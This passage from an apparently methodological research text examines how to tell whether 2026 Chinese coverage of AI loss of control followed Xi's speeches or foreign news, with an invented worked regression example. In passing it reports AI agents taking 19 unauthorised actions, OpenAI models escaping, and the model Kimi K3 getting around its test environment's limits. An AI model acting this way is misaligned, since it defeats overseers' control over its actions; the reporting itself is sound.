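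Chen Yixin, the state security minister, published his essay on the Sunday in between. The essay is a poor match for the American warnings, though its timing makes it look like a reply to them. Thorbecke (2026), in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, notes that it does not mention human extinction. Chen worried most that hostile forces could use deepfakes and influence operations to damage social stability, and then about cyber threats. Cowhig (2026), in *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, also stresses ideological security and the Party's hold on power. A Bloomberg report, which InternetUA (2026) published in Ukrainian, found no sign that Chen had timed the essay to the American calls, and noted that he repeated Xi's July complaint about countries stretching the idea of national security.

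But Chen also named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as possible dangers to Chinese infrastructure. American models evidently influenced the essay, but that week's American warnings probably didn't, because five days is very little time to write a minister's article and get it approved. Foreign products and foreign warnings need separate codes, since a single code for any reference to foreign AI would lose this distinction.

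Chinese coverage of foreign warnings should not count as agreement with them. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes talk of AI doomsday as seeming remote and distinctly Western to many people in China. Foreign warnings can increase the number of Chinese articles about loss of control without persuading most of their readers.

### The Shanghai conference

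The World AI Conference complicates attribution every year because it brings together Chinese leaders, foreign scientists and the press within a few days. In 2026 the guests included the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres. Ng and Chan also report that 29 countries signed an agreement with China to set up an AI cooperation organisation just before the opening, and that the Chinese company Moonshot released a very large model, Kimi K3, during the event. An article about the dangers of AI from that week might have been prompted by Xi, a foreign speaker, the new model or an editor who wanted more than one story from a reporter sent to Shanghai.

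Xinhua released the English text of Xi's speech at 17:40 on 17 July. The conference ended on Monday 20 July, OpenAI made its disclosure the next day, and the first of the 失控 headlines about OpenAI mentioned above appeared at 8:53 on 22 July. A researcher therefore has less than five days to observe the response to Xi before those headlines begin, and four of those days fell during the conference. Foreign news may have influenced discussion even in that period, because Hugging Face had first reported the break-in during the week of the speech, without yet knowing who was behind it.

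### Adding foreign news to the invented series

The sixteen-week example can show what an adjustment for foreign news does. Suppose the researcher also builds a weekly index of foreign news about AI loss of control. It stands at 10 for five weeks, rises to 20, 30 and 40, reaches 50 in the week of the leader's speech and 60 the week after, and then stays at 50. In the eight weeks before the speech, the Chinese share follows the index exactly:

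predicted share = 2 + 0.2 × index

Each additional 10 points on the index goes with 2 more articles per 1,000. Applying the same formula to the later weeks gives this:

| Week | Foreign-news index | Predicted share | Observed share | Left for the speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 10 | 4 | 4 | – |
| 6 | 20 | 6 | 6 | – |
| 7 | 30 | 8 | 8 | – |
| 8 | 40 | 10 | 10 | – |
| 9 (speech) | 50 | 12 | 20 | 8 |
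| 10 | 60 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 11–16 | 50 | 12 | 12 | 0 |

After accounting for foreign news, the speech can explain only the excess of 8 in the first week, which averages 1 a week over the eight weeks from the speech onward. The simple comparison of averages found a difference of 7.75 a week, so foreign news accounts for 6.75 of it. Ignoring the foreign index would have made the speech look almost eight times as important.

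The formula is less reliable than its perfect fit suggests. Five of the eight weeks it is based on are identical, so the slope depends on the other three. The index also never went above 40 before the speech, and the formula assumes that Chinese interest keeps growing at the same rate above that level. If interest had stopped growing at 40, the predicted share would have stayed at 10, and the speech would have added an average of 3.25 a week.

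### How the adjustment can remove a real effect

Chinese officials influence how widely the press reports foreign news, so if the researcher measures the index in Chinese media, the speech itself may have caused some of the index's rise. For example, editors might have held back foreign stories about runaway AI until the leader raised the subject. In that case, without the speech, the index would have stayed at 40 and the share at 10, and the true effect would again average 3.25 a week. The adjusted model's estimate would still be 1, because the model would count articles prompted by the speech as an effect of foreign news.

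Leaders also react to foreign news, so a foreign event can affect Chinese discussion through a leader's speech. Suppose an accident at an American laboratory prompts a speech, and the speech prompts most of the Chinese articles. The foreign index will predict those articles well, and the model's estimate of the speech's effect will be close to zero, although few people would have written anything without the speech.

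A model could begin to separate the effects of speeches from those of foreign news if it had data on many speeches, some near foreign events and some not, but one speech is not enough. In the example, the index is at 40 or below in every week before the speech and at 50 or above in every week from the speech onward, so a lasting effect of the speech and a lasting effect of foreign news would produce almost the same numbers. The formula attributes any change that either could explain to foreign news only because the researcher entered foreign news first.

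Building the index from foreign outlets instead of Chinese ones, and leaving out their stories about China, helps keep Chinese leaders' influence out of it. Beijing does not decide how often Reuters writes about Anthropic, but foreign papers do report on Xi's speeches, and counting those reports would put the speeches back into the index. The researcher can measure pickup separately, as the number of Chinese articles per foreign article. If pickup rises after a leader speaks while the foreign total stays level, the leader has probably made foreign warnings easier to print, which would be a form of licence even if every article cites an American source.

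The index should also cover earlier weeks. A journalist may respond to a foreign story within the hour, but a speech in July may reflect an event in April. Allowing for long delays means estimating more quantities from the same data, so this would work better for newspaper coverage than for Xi's few statements.

### Separating foreign from domestic causes

**Wording** is the most direct clue to whether a text follows foreign news or Xi. A text that credits Reuters, follows an American essay section by section or repeats a translator's mistake has a foreign source. One that asks officials to take "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险) seriously is almost certainly following Xi. The term 失控 alone doesn't help, because Xi used it and it is also the ordinary translation of "out of control". Chinese journalists would have used it for OpenAI's escaped models even if Xi never had.

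Many texts refer to both foreign news and leadership statements. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026), an August article by a Tsinghua professor, begins with a British institute's report of 19 unauthorised actions by American AI agents, turns to Xi's speech and then discusses Mythos. Picking one as the cause would be arbitrary, so coders should be able to record several.

A researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek also seems to have mixed domestic and foreign influences. He posted his fears about the future of AI on the same Sunday as Chen's essay, and *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Irene Zhang, 2026) translates the post. The occasion was a new DeepSeek model, and he thought society might end up either with communism or like the world of the video game Cyberpunk 2077. He didn't take that choice from an American essay. But he also singled out Anthropic as the company he least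 wanted in charge, in a week when Anthropic was getting heavy news coverage.

Some journalists say what prompted the discussion. China Newsweek's *巨头慌了* (2026), published nine days after the Shanghai speech, attributes the renewed worry about AI loss of control to OpenAI's disclosures. It then quotes Liu Zhiyuan, a Tsinghua computer scientist, who thought the OpenAI case showed that people overestimate the risk. If everyone had been following Xi, a professor would probably not have played down the danger in a state-run magazine so soon after Xi had called for measures against it.

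Foreign news can also carry warnings from Chinese speakers. In April 2026 the American senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on existential risk with Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, who had both been issuing similar warnings in China for years. Duff describes a commentary on the panel that several Chinese sites carried. In August, by contrast, a British institute found that a Chinese model, Kimi K3, had got around the limits of its test environment. For a study of timing, it makes more sense to classify articles by the event that prompted them than by the nationality of their ideas.

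Foreign events with no leadership statement nearby are a cleaner test of whether foreign news alone can increase discussion of loss of control. Mythos is the best recent candidate. It came 66 days after the readout of Xi's January session and 55 days before *Qiushi* published the speech, so it was not close to any public leadership statement. If articles on loss of control rose in April 2026, foreign news was enough to produce a rise. If articles on hacking rose but articles on loss of control did not, Mythos was the wrong kind of event for this test. The ChinaTalk translations suggest that this is quite likely. Chinese commentary on Anthropic's dispute with the American government has the same drawback. Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* shows writers using the dispute to criticise American claims about national security, and a wider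 search for "AI" and 安全 would probably include such commentary.

**Statements made in quiet weeks** are the reverse case, and they are harder to find because leaders tend to save their most prominent statements for large events. Xi's speech of 8 July 2026, which Trivium China read as a sign of growing wariness, fell outside the conference week. But that same month, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to slow development. The publication of his January speech on 1 June is a better choice, since there was no conference that week and Trump's visit was about two weeks past. However, a phrase inside a long speech in a theory journal attracts far less attention than a keynote, so a small response in June would not show that the July speech had little effect.

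Coverage in state and commercial outlets should differ if foreign news is the cause. Duff's evidence suggests that specialist WeChat accounts take up Western warnings within a day, while Party media mostly ignore them. A rise that begins in commercial outlets after a foreign event, while Party media coverage stays flat, therefore suggests that foreign news caused it. If the rise begins in Party media when nothing has happened abroad, the leadership is the more likely cause. The researcher has to classify each article by its original source, because Sina hosts both commercial and state reports, and The Paper's article on "AI 2027" came from AI Era.

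This test is stronger if it compares two similar foreign events, one before a leadership statement and one after. Suppose each event produces 200 articles in the foreign press and 40 in Chinese commercial outlets, but Party media publish 2 articles about the first event and 20 about the second. Foreign coverage was the same both times, so the leader's statement is a good candidate explanation for the increase in Party media, and it seems to have made no difference to the commercial outlets.

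The real events of 2026 fit this pattern loosely. State-affiliated outlets had mostly ignored the four Western essays, but after Xi's July speech they reported OpenAI's accident and the Anthropic researchers' warnings within about two days. The speech may explain the change, but the accident was also more newsworthy than an essay, and it embarrassed an American company. Party media had a further reason to like the story because, according to the second half of the Science and Technology Daily headline, a Chinese open-source model had come to the rescue.
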